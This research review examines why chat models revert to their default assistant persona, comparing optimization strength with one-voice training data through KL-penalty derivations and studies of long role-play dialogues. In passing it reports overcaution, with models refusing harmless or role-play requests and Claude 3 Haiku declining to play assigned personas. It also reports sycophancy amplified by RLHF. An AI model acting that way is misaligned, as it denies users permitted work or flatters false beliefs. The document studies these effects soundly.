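# Optimization strength and one-voice training data as causes of reversion to the default assistant persona

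## The default persona, reversion to it, and two explanations

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude answer as a polite, well-informed assistant unless something in their context calls for a different character. This assistant character is the default persona. A user, or a company building a product on the model, can assign another persona by describing it in a prompt. The model will usually adopt the assigned persona, but maintaining it is harder, and the slide back to the default is called reversion. The two main candidate causes in a model's training are how strongly the training optimizes the model and how uniform the voice in the training data is.

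In an invented example, a user tells a model to be Brannock, a gruff mechanic on a cargo ship with no patience for passengers, and asks why the engine is knocking. The model replies, "Bearing's shot. Told the captain in March. Hand me that wrench and mind your sleeves." Fifteen turns later, after questions about filters and coolant, the user asks how often the oil needs changing. The model answers, "Great question! Oil change intervals depend on several factors," then lists five bullet points and offers to help with anything else. The advice may be sound, but the model has reverted to its default assistant persona, though the user never asked it to stop being Brannock.

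### From a base model to an assistant

Developers first train a language model to predict how text continues, using books, news articles, code and web forums. The result is called a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, illustrates how demanding this prediction task is with a story in which Linda wants a job reference from David, who secretly wants the same job. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to track what each character believes and wants. A base model therefore learns to write in the voices of many characters and has no settled voice of its own. It will continue whatever text it is given, whether a pirate's monologue or a tax form.

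Developers can get a rough assistant from a base model by giving it a transcript of a helpful assistant at work and letting it write the assistant's next line. Post-training makes this arrangement permanent by training the model further, mostly on dialogues between a user and an assistant, which adjusts its weights until the assistant's turns come out as the developer wants. Marks and colleagues view this as refining one of the many characters the base model can play.

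Post-training mainly uses four methods, which differ in their inputs. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes prompts with example replies and makes each example reply more probable. Taken to its limit, SFT would put all the probability on the example reply. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and shifts the model toward the preferred one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also starts with human comparisons, but uses them to train a separate reward model that scores replies. The chat model then writes its own replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether the answer is right, which suits mathematics and code.

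These methods affect a model's voice differently. SFT trains the model directly to imitate the style of the example replies. In DPO, style affects training through the difference between the two replies. In RLHF and RLVR, the model writes the replies itself, so it starts with the voice it learned in earlier stages, and the reward strengthens some of its habits over others. A program that checks only the final answer doesn't directly reward courtesy or gruffness, but it can still favour one of them if correct answers come more often in that style.

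Training of this kind can lead to what Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls over-optimization, in which a model learns too much from a given reward and then does worse outside the conditions it trained on. The standard way to limit this in RLHF is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before the stage began, called the reference model, and compare how probable the training model's replies are under each model. They subtract a large penalty from the reward when the reference model would hardly ever have produced the text. The KL coefficient is the weight of that penalty, so a larger coefficient keeps the model closer to its starting point.

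In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert writes the KL coefficient as beta, so a large beta means a strong tie to the starting model. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) use beta for one divided by that coefficient, which they call the inverse temperature, so a large beta there means a weak tie.

Optimization pressure is a broader term for how far training pushes a model toward its target, whether through more steps or a weaker tie to the starting model. Removing the KL penalty still leaves some restraint. Lambert describes research in which reinforcement learning without the penalty tended to settle on solutions close to the original model, because it learns from the model's own output.

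### What counts as reversion

Recognising reversion requires knowing what the model sounds like when nobody has assigned it a character. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model with no persona in its instructions as the baseline. Over dialogues of more than 100 rounds, characters such as HAL 9000 faded toward that baseline and not into arbitrary behaviour. A change counts as reversion only if it moves toward the baseline, so if Brannock had turned into a poet by turn fifteen, he would have lost his persona without reverting.

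A model can also revert within a single reply, starting with a sentence or two in character and then answering as the assistant. In a related failure, the character never properly appears. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, asked a model playing a six-year-old for the melting point of iron, and it answered 1,538 degrees Celsius. They also told models to play a student who is bad at mathematics. Qwen-2.5-14B, an openly released model, still solved 91 per cent of the problems, against 92.5 per cent when it played a good student. Olmo-3.1-32B dropped from 89 to 19 per cent on the same instruction, so the difficulty varies a great deal between models. Strictly, these are failures of steerability, the ability to enact a persona faithfully when told to. They bear on reversion because little keeps a model in a character it can barely adopt.

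In a case of reversion proper from February 2026, an always-on personal agent called Paul, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, stopped answering as Paul and began to refer to Paul as somebody else. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) traces this to the surrounding software, which kept the conversation history but sent the persona description only on the first turn of a session. Fraile Navarro had first suspected the repeated automated check-ins that filled the conversation. When he rebuilt the set-up, 37 of 40 sessions without the description showed at least one sign of failure, compared with none of the 20 in which the software re-sent it every turn. Increasing the number of check-ins from one to fifteen did not raise the failure rate.

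Some agents seemed to recover once the user contradicted them. Fraile Navarro asked 18 of these agents who was speaking, and by his later, more careful coding, only one still answered as Paul. All 17 agents that had kept the description answered as Paul. A missing prompt is enough to explain why Paul was vulnerable, but not why "I'm Claude" replaced him rather than some other character, which does trace back to training.

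Persona drift is a wider term for any unrequested movement between personas. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses it for movement away from the default persona, the opposite of reversion. The researchers recorded the internal activations of three open models playing 275 different roles. They found that the activations varied mainly along a line from fantastical characters to assistant-like ones, with the default persona near the assistant-like end. They then ran simulated conversations with no persona assigned. The models stayed near the default when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the model's own nature.

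Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to the assistant persona. Despite the apparent tension, this is compatible with Dong and colleagues' description of an assistant persona that persists when users ask for a different character. Lu and colleagues' finding concerns activations in conversations where nobody asked for a character, while Dong and colleagues' concerns the content of replies to such requests. A model may well drift from its default unasked and still resist an explicit request to leave it. But evidence that models drift away from the assistant persona does not support the claim that they revert to it.

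### Two explanations, and what hangs on them

The optimization explanation is that strong training pressure amplifies a small preference. Suppose that raters, or the reward model fitted to their choices, slightly prefer the assistant's orderly manner to a mechanic's grunts. Weak optimization would make the model slightly favour that manner, while strong optimization would make it use little else. Other voices would become so improbable that a line in a prompt could no longer bring them back or sustain them. Dierking and colleagues make a similar argument about opinions, where a slight majority among annotators can become a strong preference for the majority view. If this explanation is right, training on the same data with weaker optimization would leave Brannock largely intact.

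The data explanation attributes reversion to one-voice data, in which nearly all of the model's turns are in the same assistant manner, even if the questions range from tax law to sonnets. Such data gives the model an enormous number of examples of answering as the assistant and hardly any of staying in character as a mechanic for thirty turns. The model only has to learn that its turns are where the assistant speaks, not that the assistant's voice is better than others. This doesn't require unusual optimization pressure, since any training thorough enough to teach the replies will also teach the voice. The remedy would be persona-varied data, in which the model's turns are written in, or conditioned on, many different personas.

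Dong and colleagues attribute reversion to the assistant persona to "strong priors" that post-training instils. Both explanations fit that phrase, but a developer who wants to fix the problem has to choose between them. If optimization pressure is the cause, the fix is to train for fewer steps or with a larger KL coefficient. That runs against current practice. Lambert notes that the 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and the Kimi models use no KL penalty at all. In his own project on terminal agents, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team set it to zero.

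If the data are to blame, a developer can keep the optimization pressure and change whose voice the model trains on. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) is one attempt. It starts from the finding that RLVR can suppress persona styles that fit less well with correct reasoning, and it applies the same kind of reward to a model prompted with many different personas. A developer who picks the wrong remedy wastes effort and still releases a Brannock who reverts to the default assistant. Reversion also matters in more ordinary uses. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give the example of a tutor told to teach by asking questions, which is of little use once it starts giving out the answers. Prompting alone does not reliably prevent this. In *Lecture 13* of the same course, Lambert says that prompting gets "shockingly far, but not stable".

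### What each explanation predicts

Combining the two suspected causes, optimization strength and one-voice data, gives four kinds of training, and the two explanations make different predictions for two of them. "Weak" optimization means roughly the minimum post-training needed to make a usable assistant, because a model with no post-training has no settled default to revert to. The table also includes a third possibility, that the two causes multiply, so heavy reversion needs both.

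| | Weak optimization | Strong optimization |
|---|---|---|
| One-voice data | Optimization explanation: little reversion. Data explanation: much. If the causes multiply: little. | Much reversion on all three. |
| Persona-varied data | Little reversion on all three. | Optimization explanation: much reversion. Data explanation: little. If the causes multiply: little. |

Strong training on one-voice data is closest to what many developers have probably done, but it can't tell the two explanations apart because both causes are present. Weak training on one-voice data and strong training on persona-varied data are more informative. Much reversion in the first case and little in the second would favour the data explanation, and the reverse would favour the optimization explanation. Little reversion in both would mean that the causes multiply, while a moderate amount in both would suggest that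 they add. If reversion were about equal in all four cases, neither cause could be the main one.

The idea that the two causes multiply is worth taking seriously because optimization pressure enlarges whatever gap between voices the reward or the examples contain. If two voices earn the same reward, there is no gap to enlarge. Anyone who attributes reversion to optimization and expects heavy reversion even with persona-varied data must therefore assume that the reward still favors the assistant's manner to some degree, for instance because raters mark down a rude mechanic even when they asked for one. That is plausible, but it is a claim about the data as much as about pressure. The data explanation also depends on pressure, because training has to run long enough for the model to learn the one voice, and past some point longer training amounts to more pressure.

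The column headings do not mean the same thing for every method. Dierking and colleagues warn that their measures of pressure can rank settings within one training set-up but do not form a common scale. A thousand steps of SFT and a thousand steps of RLHF do not apply the same pressure, so comparisons along a row of the table are only safe within a single method.

### Why ordinary releases cannot separate the causes

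Comparing a released model's checkpoints (the saved copies of its weights from the end of each training stage) can show where reversion sets in but not what causes it, because developers change several things at once between stages. Olmo 3 is an unusually good case for this comparison, since its developer published the weights and the data for every stage, but its stages also differ in several ways. Its reasoning version was trained with SFT on about 2.3 million example replies generated by two other models, then DPO on about 200,000 pairs, then RLVR on about 105,000 prompts with no KL penalty (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*). If the DPO checkpoint reverted more than the SFT checkpoint, the cause could be the method, the content of the pairs, or the additional training.

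Comparing the Instruct and reasoning versions of Olmo 3 does not cleanly test the data explanation, because the two differ in amount of training as well as in data. Both went through the same three kinds of stage, but the Instruct version's SFT stage started from the reasoning version's SFT checkpoint and added about 2.2 million examples. According to Karouzos and colleagues, one earlier study traced the loss of variety in models' output to DPO, another to the reward step and a third to SFT, but each used a different kind of task and none separated the effect of the data's make-up from that of the method. All of this work measures how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from one another, which is related to reversion but does not measure it directly.

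Newer recipes are more complicated. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace the change from the single pipeline of InstructGPT in 2022 (SFT, a reward model, then reinforcement learning) to systems of 2026 in which developers train many specialist models, more than ten in some cases, and then teach one general model to match them. In Llama 3, from 2024, data and optimization are hard to separate because the developers used a reward model to choose training data. In each of six rounds, they had models write several replies per prompt, trained on the ones the reward model scored highest, and used the best models to start the next round. If the reward model favored one manner, optimization in the early rounds would have produced one-voice data for the later ones.

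To separate the two causes, an experimenter has to vary one during training and hold the other fixed. Dierking and colleagues kept a one-sided set of questions fixed and varied the number of steps and the inverse temperature. This corresponds to moving along the top row of the table, although they steered a cultural value rather than a character. *PerMix-RLVR* keeps the verifiable reward and changes the personas, which corresponds to moving down a column.

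## How reversion is measured, and what stands in for it

Most of the evidence for either explanation comes from experiments that measured something other than reversion. Those results support an explanation only to the extent that their measures track reversion.

Dierking and colleagues distinguish two effects of post-training, both different from reversion. In default collapse, the model replies mostly from one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify any. In steerability loss, asking for another perspective works less well, or works only with stronger and less natural prompting. For example, a model that answers every neutral question about engine oil as the polite assistant has a collapsed default. If it also can't sound like a mechanic when told to be Brannock, it has lost steerability. If it sounds like him for ten turns and then starts offering bullet points, it has reverted.

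### Following a character for a hundred rounds

Luz de Araujo and colleagues made the most direct measurement. They tested seven released chat models: two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt and the office manager Michael Scott. Throughout each conversation, the system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) contained the character's description and an order to stay in character even when challenged. As a baseline, the models also went through the same conversations without a persona.

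Every conversation contained 102 user messages and was one of two types. In persona-directed dialogues, the user interviewed the character about topics such as childhood and favourite books. In goal-oriented dialogues, the user sent requests that real people had made to chatbots, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon. The researchers ran each dialogue twice, with the messages in a different order each time.

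A separate language model rated each reply from 1 to 5 on style, knowledge of the character's background, and the absence of out-of-character remarks, such as a mention of being a language model. The researchers also cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from before the first message to after the last, and asked test questions at each one. This let them ask hundreds of questions at every stage without generating hundreds of long conversations.

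In the goal-oriented dialogues, the ratings were significantly below their starting level by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, they were significantly lower only in the final rounds. A falling rating could mean reversion or just worse acting, so the comparison with the no-persona baseline matters more. To make that comparison, the researchers asked 44 open-ended personality questions and had the judge score the answers on the Big Five traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. As the dialogues went on, the scores moved away from the character's known profile and toward those of the same model with no persona, especially in the goal-oriented dialogues.

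The wording of the replies changed in the same direction. The researchers used software to find combinations of words that distinguished a model in character from the same model without a persona, the baseline. For example, "Gaston" and "fights" in the same reply marked the character, and "As an AI" marked the baseline. After the full dialogues, the software found 41 per cent fewer distinguishing combinations (95 per cent confidence interval 36.5 to 45.7).

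The evidence from answer quality is weaker. Models in character at first answered general questions worse than the baseline did, but gradually caught up in the interviews. However, when one of the researchers rated a sample of these answers by hand, agreement with the judge was only slightly better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The gap can also close without reversion if the baseline gets worse, as happened late in the goal-oriented dialogues on a test of following precise instructions about the form of an answer.

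Refusals were much easier to judge, with a kappa of 0.96. In character, the models at first refused fewer harmful requests than the baseline, but their refusals rose to its level as the dialogues grew longer. They refused more harmless requests than the baseline from the start, and the gap grew during the interviews, so not every score moved toward the default.

Two replies from Gemma 3 27B show two forms that reversion can take. In both, the model was still under instructions to play the vampire Lestat but had dropped the character. Asked what kind of drug crack is after 102 rounds of interview, it replied, "I am programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant," and declined to answer. After 102 rounds of practical requests, it answered the same question with an orderly breakdown of the drug and its dangers.

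Long conversations can overflow a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and the persona description might then drop out. Luz de Araujo and colleagues ruled this out by counting tokens, the word fragments that models process. The longest dialogues had between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, depending on the model, and every model's window held at least 131,000. Length also did not explain the difference between interviews and practical requests, which remained when the researchers compared dialogues with similar token counts.

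This check does not show whether a description still inside the context window has less effect as other text accumulates. The researchers suggest that it does, and that the model then falls back on its "strong pretrained priors". They also found that larger models lost less of their characters, though the loss was significant even in the largest. Because they tested only finished models, their results cannot separate the effect of optimization pressure from that of one-voice data.

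### Role-play scores

Most role-play tests are much shorter. *PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on 200 personas, using 10,000 questions written for those personas. Two judge models scored the answers from 1 to 5 on five tasks. One task, persona consistency, tests whether the model stays true to the persona's described attributes when asked about them directly. The others cover the persona's choice of action, reasons for acting, way of speaking and avoidance of toxic language. The overall PersonaScore is the average of the five scores.

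GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest PersonaScore, 4.51, and Claude 3 Haiku had the lowest, 3.64. Haiku refused to play its part 8.5 times as often as the model with the next-highest refusal rate, often on the grounds that it was an "AI Assistant". These refusals show the default persona, but they are failures of steerability because Haiku had not taken up the character. PersonaScore also averages over separate answers, so it can't show whether a model gradually loses a character. A low score could equally come from a model that had adopted a character that was neither the assigned one nor the default. The rubric for persona consistency in *A Thousand Words or An Image* (2025) is a little closer to a test for reversion, since it requires that a reply not reveal the persona as an AI.

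High scores also need caution. For the persona of a 22-year-old writer from London, PersonaGym gave three models' replies 4.5, 4.5 and 4.0, while human raters gave them 2.0, 2.0 and 3.0. Only one reply used British vernacular, and none had the sophistication that Samuel and colleagues expected of a writer describing a work of art. The default persona also produces competent, generic prose, so a lenient judge could miss reversion. On persona consistency, the rank correlation between PersonaGym's scores and human scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85 across the three models the researchers checked.

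*Beyond Recall* (2026) also points out, as a limitation of PersonaGym, that a model can keep up a character's voice while making the wrong decisions for that character. For example, the student who is supposed to be bad at mathematics but solves nine problems in ten could still sound convincingly confused throughout.

### Steerability in both directions

Dierking and colleagues tested steerability with questions about everyday decisions, each offering two actions that express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. They instructed the model to answer according to each value separately. They presented the two actions in both orders and averaged the probabilities, in case the model favoured whichever option came first. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions.

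The two-sided rule matters because a model that ignores its instructions can still appear to follow them. A model that always picks the individualist action complies with every instruction to be individualist and with none to be collectivist. Averaging over the instructions would give it 50 per cent, but the two-sided test gives it zero.

This is a good test of whether a model can adopt a perspective at all, but not of whether it can sustain one, and the seven models in the long dialogues started in character before they lost it. Multiple-choice answers also have almost no voice, so Dierking and colleagues had models respond in their own words as well. They found that some models could still argue for a view after they had stopped choosing it from a list. A measured loss of steerability therefore depends partly on the form of the question.

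### Asking the model who it is

A researcher can also ask the model the question directly, as Fraile Navarro did with the agents that had stopped answering as Paul. *SPASM* (2026) asks the persona fixed questions before a conversation and again during it, including "What motivates you at this stage of your life?", and measures how much the later answers differ in meaning from the original ones. This measure doesn't show which way the answers moved, so identifying the drift as reversion would require comparing them with the no-persona baseline.

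*ContextEcho* (2026) measures movement away from the default assistant. It asks 25 questions at 12 positions in long coding sessions, and a judge scores the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant). In one case, a model disclaimed any preference when its context held filler text, but firmly chose Python when asked the same question after a real coding session. Lu and colleagues also measure distance from the assistant, using internal activations instead of answers. Either scale could register reversion if the conversation began with an assigned persona.

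A model's self-report may also differ from its behaviour. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately. A persona fills in a personality questionnaire, then chooses actions in set scenarios and answers open-ended questions, and the paper calculates how well its behaviour correlates with its self-report. A high correlation shows that the persona is coherent, but a fully reverted model could also be coherent if it both described itself as an assistant and behaved like one.

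### Output diversity as a stand-in

Karouzos and colleagues measured output diversity by sampling 16 replies per prompt and comparing them. They assigned no persona, so their results bear at most on default collapse.

To compare replies by meaning, researchers convert each one into an embedding, which is a list of numbers treated as a vector. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. The simplest measure of diversity is the average cosine distance over all pairs of replies.

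*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) proposes a measure that works more like a count. It takes the matrix of similarities between all n replies, divides every entry by n, and finds the eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which are never negative and add up to 1. When the replies fall into groups, with identical replies within each group and no similarity between groups, the non-zero eigenvalues are each group's share of the total. The score is exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), the exponential of the eigenvalues' entropy. It gives the effective number of distinct replies, from 1 when all are identical to n when no two are at all alike.

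Suppose that a model answers a question about oil changes four times. Three replies are paraphrases of the same careful assistant paragraph, and the fourth is "Every port. Next question." For simplicity, let the paraphrases have a similarity of 1 to one another and 0 to the mechanic's reply. Of the six possible pairs, three have distance 0 and three have distance 1, so the average distance is 0.5. The eigenvalues are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, their entropy is 0.56, and the Vendi score is 1.75. The same arithmetic gives these values for other mixtures:

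| Four replies | Average distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All paraphrases of one reply | 0 | 1 |
| Three of one kind, one of another | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Two of one kind, two of another | 0.67 | 2 |
| All unrelated | 1 | 4 |

When the number of kinds of reply increases from two to four, the Vendi score doubles but the average distance rises only by half. Friedman and Dieng prefer the Vendi score partly because average distance becomes less sensitive as diversity grows.

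Neither measure shows which voice is in the majority. Three mechanics and one assistant would also score 0.5 and 1.75. Real answers to one question also share a topic, so the scores understate the difference in voice. If each of two assistant replies had a similarity of 0.6 to each of two mechanic replies, the average distance would be only 0.27 and the Vendi score 1.65. Four different maintenance schedules, all in the assistant's voice, might well score higher. Friedman and Dieng let the user choose the similarity function, so a researcher could base one on style alone and use it to count voices. Karouzos and colleagues instead used general-purpose sentence embeddings, which are meant to capture meaning.

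### When the measures disagree

A model can have a narrow default and still be easy to steer. Dierking and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 toward one side of a value until its two-sided steerability was close to zero. They then briefly trained it to identify which of two answers matched a described view. Steerability rose to over 90 per cent on new questions, while the model largely kept its one-sided default. They acknowledge that the similar wording of the two tasks may account for some of the gain. A diversity test with neutral prompts would probably have shown little change, even though the model had gone from ignoring requests for the other side to following nearly all of them.

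A model's replies can become more varied in wording while becoming more alike in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues compared the Olmo 3 base model with the finished reasoning version on prompts for short stories. A measure of lexical variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, and the Vendi score fell from 6.9 effective replies to about 2.6, out of a possible 16. This result concerns meaning rather than voice, but a model could similarly vary its phrasing without leaving the default persona.

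| Measure | What it can show about reversion | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the no-persona baseline over a long dialogue (Luz de Araujo and colleagues) | Whether and when an assigned persona fades, and whether it fades toward the default | Which part of training is responsible. A gap may also close because the baseline gets worse. |
| Role-play scores (Samuel and colleagues) | How well a model plays a persona in separate answers | Change over a conversation, or whether a failed persona resembles the default |
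| Two-sided steerability (Dierking and colleagues) | Whether a model can adopt either of two opposed perspectives when told to | Whether it can sustain the perspective, or, in multiple-choice form, anything about voice |
| Direct identity questions (*SPASM*) | Whether a model still describes itself as the assigned persona | Whether its manner and decisions fit that description. Without a baseline, also the direction of any change. |
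| Average embedding distance and Vendi score (Karouzos and colleagues) | How narrow the default is that a model might revert to | Whose voice dominates, whether a prompt can bring out another, and how long an assigned persona would last |

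## The case that strong optimization is the cause

The optimization explanation can be stated exactly for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The training objective has a known solution, which gives the probability of every reply when the objective is fully optimized. One can use it to calculate how small a preference for the assistant's manner can displace an assigned persona at a given optimization strength.

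### The objective and its optimum

Take a single prompt, including any persona description and the conversation so far. Let q(y) be the probability that the starting model gives reply y, p(y) the probability after training, r(y) the reward for that reply, and k the KL coefficient, so that 1/k is the inverse temperature. Training looks for the p that maximizes

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − k Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)],

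where both sums run over all possible replies. The left-hand sum is the average reward. The right-hand sum is the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model.

To find the maximum, define a candidate solution

p\*(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/k) / Z, with Z = Σ q(y) exp(r(y)/k),

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = k ln[p\*(y)/q(y)] + k ln Z. Put this in place of r(y) in the objective, and the terms in q cancel:

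J(p) = k ln Z − k Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/p\*(y)].

The term k ln Z does not depend on p. The remaining sum is another KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when p equals p\*, so p\* is the optimum. Training multiplies each reply's starting probability by the exponential of inverse temperature times reward, then rescales the probabilities. This result applies to both RLHF and DPO, which Dierking and colleagues note have the same objective.

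For any two replies a and b, Z cancels out of the ratio:

p\*(a)/p\*(b) = q(a)/q(b) × exp[(r(a) − r(b))/k].

Only the gap between the two rewards matters. Because that gap is always divided by k, multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying the inverse temperature by ten. An inverse temperature of 50 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

### A gap of 0.05

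Suppose that a starting model told to play Brannock stays in character in 80 per cent of its replies and answers as the assistant in the rest, and that graders slightly favour the assistant, so each assistant reply gets a reward 0.05 higher than each in-character reply. Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a reward gap of d means that a rater prefers the higher-scoring reply with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)). With a gap of 0.05, raters would prefer the assistant reply 51.2 per cent of the time.

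The starting odds of staying in character are 4 to 1. At an inverse temperature of 10, training multiplies them by exp(−0.5), or 0.61, which leaves 2.4 to 1. The multiplier is 0.082 at an inverse temperature of 50 and 0.0067 at 100. Converted back to percentages, with two other cases for comparison, the share of replies in character is:

| Reward gap | Before training | Inverse temperature 10 | 50 | 100 |
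|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant favoured by 0.05 | 80% | 71% | 25% | 3% |
| No gap | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Character favoured by 0.05 | 80% | 87% | 98% | 99.8% |

Strong optimization amplifies an existing preference between the default assistant and the persona. If neither is preferred, the model stays in character as often as before, however strong the optimization. If the persona is preferred, strong optimization makes the model more likely to stay in character.

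In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) reach the same conclusion about a different habit, agreeing with a user's false belief. They write that optimization pressure "can amplify but does not create" such biases. They collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many prompts and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then applied pressure through best-of-N, which samples N replies from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and less common on the others. The test measured sycophancy and did not change the model's weights, so it supports the principle but shows nothing about reversion.

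Their analysis also shows that the Brannock example is too simple, because replies in the same voice don't all earn the same reward. The optimum depends on each voice's average of exp(r/k), not its average reward, and at high inverse temperatures a few excellent replies can dominate that average. Suppose assistant replies all earn 0.05, while 99 in 100 in-character replies earn nothing and the other earns 0.2. The assistant has the higher average reward, and the in-character share at first falls, to 72 per cent at an inverse temperature of 10 and 69 per cent at 20. But by 50 it has risen to 99 per cent, made up almost entirely of the replies that earn 0.2. A small average preference for the assistant is therefore not enough to predict heavy reversion under strong optimization; the assistant's best replies must also earn more than the character's best.

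### From a single reply to a conversation

So far the starting model's 80 per cent has been a constant. In a real conversation it may fall, because each new turn adds text that has nothing to do with the persona, and pressure then exaggerates the fall. With the assistant favoured by 0.05 and an inverse temperature of 50:

| Starting model stays in character | Trained model stays in character |
|---|---|
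| 99% | 89% |
| 95% | 61% |
| 80% | 25% |

Characters often begin well and revert later. The optimization explanation's best account of this is probably that training turns a slow fade in the starting model into a steep one. This fits the long dialogues that Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran, but they tested only finished models, so their results don't show whether characters fade more slowly in the starting models.

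By the same arithmetic, if a fuller description of Brannock makes the starting model stay in character 99.9 per cent of the time, the trained model still does so 87 per cent of the time at an inverse temperature of 100. At 1,000, the gap of 0.05 divides the odds of staying in character by about 5 × 10²¹, and no prompt anyone could write would make up for that.

### Mode concentration and preference collapse

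An inverse temperature of 1,000 corresponds to a KL coefficient of 0.001, which GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe as commonly used. They calculate that at this setting, if two replies start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one is more than 10⁴³ times as likely at the optimum. They argue that reinforcement learning can reduce diversity even when exploration is good and the algorithm works correctly, because the optimum of the objective itself is often concentrated on a single kind of high-reward reply (a single mode). The 2026 version of the paper makes this claim for both common forms of the KL penalty.

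They give a separate reason for the case where rewards are equal, which is usual among correct answers in RLVR. The ratio formula then preserves the starting model's proportions of those answers. If the starting model solves a problem one way fifteen times as often as another, the trained model will too, and changing the KL coefficient won't alter that ratio.

When two replies differ in both reward and starting probability, the formula gives the exact KL coefficient at which they become equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a small simulation with two good answers, where the rarer one earned a reward of 1.0 and the more common one earned 0.75. They predicted the preference would flip at a coefficient of 0.132, and it flipped between 0.15 and 0.10. For Brannock, the two voices become equally likely at a coefficient of about 0.036, or an inverse temperature of 28.

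Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that if 51 per cent of raters prefer one reply and 49 per cent prefer the other, a model that maximizes reward with no penalty will always give the majority's reply. They call this loss of minority preferences "preference collapse". A KL penalty reduces the effect, but the penalty weakens as the inverse temperature rises. If the model initially gives both replies equally often, it will end up giving the majority's reply 51 per cent of the time at an inverse temperature of 1, 60 per cent at 10 and 98 per cent at 100.

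Their main criticism, however, concerns the starting model. Even with a KL coefficient of 1 and a reward model that represents raters perfectly, the trained model matches the raters only if the starting model was evenly balanced. If it favoured one reply 99 to 1, training on nearly even preferences leaves it close to 99 to 1. When the researchers sampled pairs of replies from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting models' relative probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. Length may explain part of this gap, since a long reply is less probable than a short one whatever its content. Still, the result weakens the case for blaming optimization alone. If SFT produced a model that rarely stays in character, weaker reinforcement learning will preserve that problem.

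A formal objection to the word "collapse" also comes from *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which proves that if the starting model gives every output some probability, so does the optimum under a KL penalty. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but it holds even if an output's probability is one in 10²¹. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty more usefully as a force that only opposes the pressure toward collapse and that developers have to tune.

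The more serious reservation is that real training does not reach the optimum. Developers stop early, reward models are imperfect, and models trained with reinforcement learning tend to stay near their starting point even without a penalty, as Lambert describes. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces the bias, though it can't eliminate the bias because training still moves toward the same optimum. The enormous ratios are best read as showing the direction in which training moves a model, not how far it gets.

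If a reward gap is half of the cause, a developer can also address the gap without changing the optimization pressure. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the rewards of good but rare replies just enough to make all good replies equally likely at the optimum. In the Brannock example, a bonus of 0.05 for staying in character would keep his share at 80 per cent at any inverse temperature.

### Do graders favour the assistant?

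GX-Chen and colleagues write about outputs in general, and Xiao and colleagues write about preferences between replies. None of these arguments is about personas, so applying them to reversion is an inference. It assumes that graders prefer the assistant's voice even when the prompt has assigned another one.

The nearest evidence comes from *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether reward models' judgements of role-play match people's. Each test item had a character description, a dialogue and two possible final replies, one of which human annotators had judged better. On the items about role consistency (fidelity to the persona and its tone), 17 openly released reward models picked the better reply between 39 and 70 per cent of the time. Three did worse than guessing, which would score 50 per cent. A reward model that Ding and colleagues trained on role-play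 rankings scored 80 per cent.

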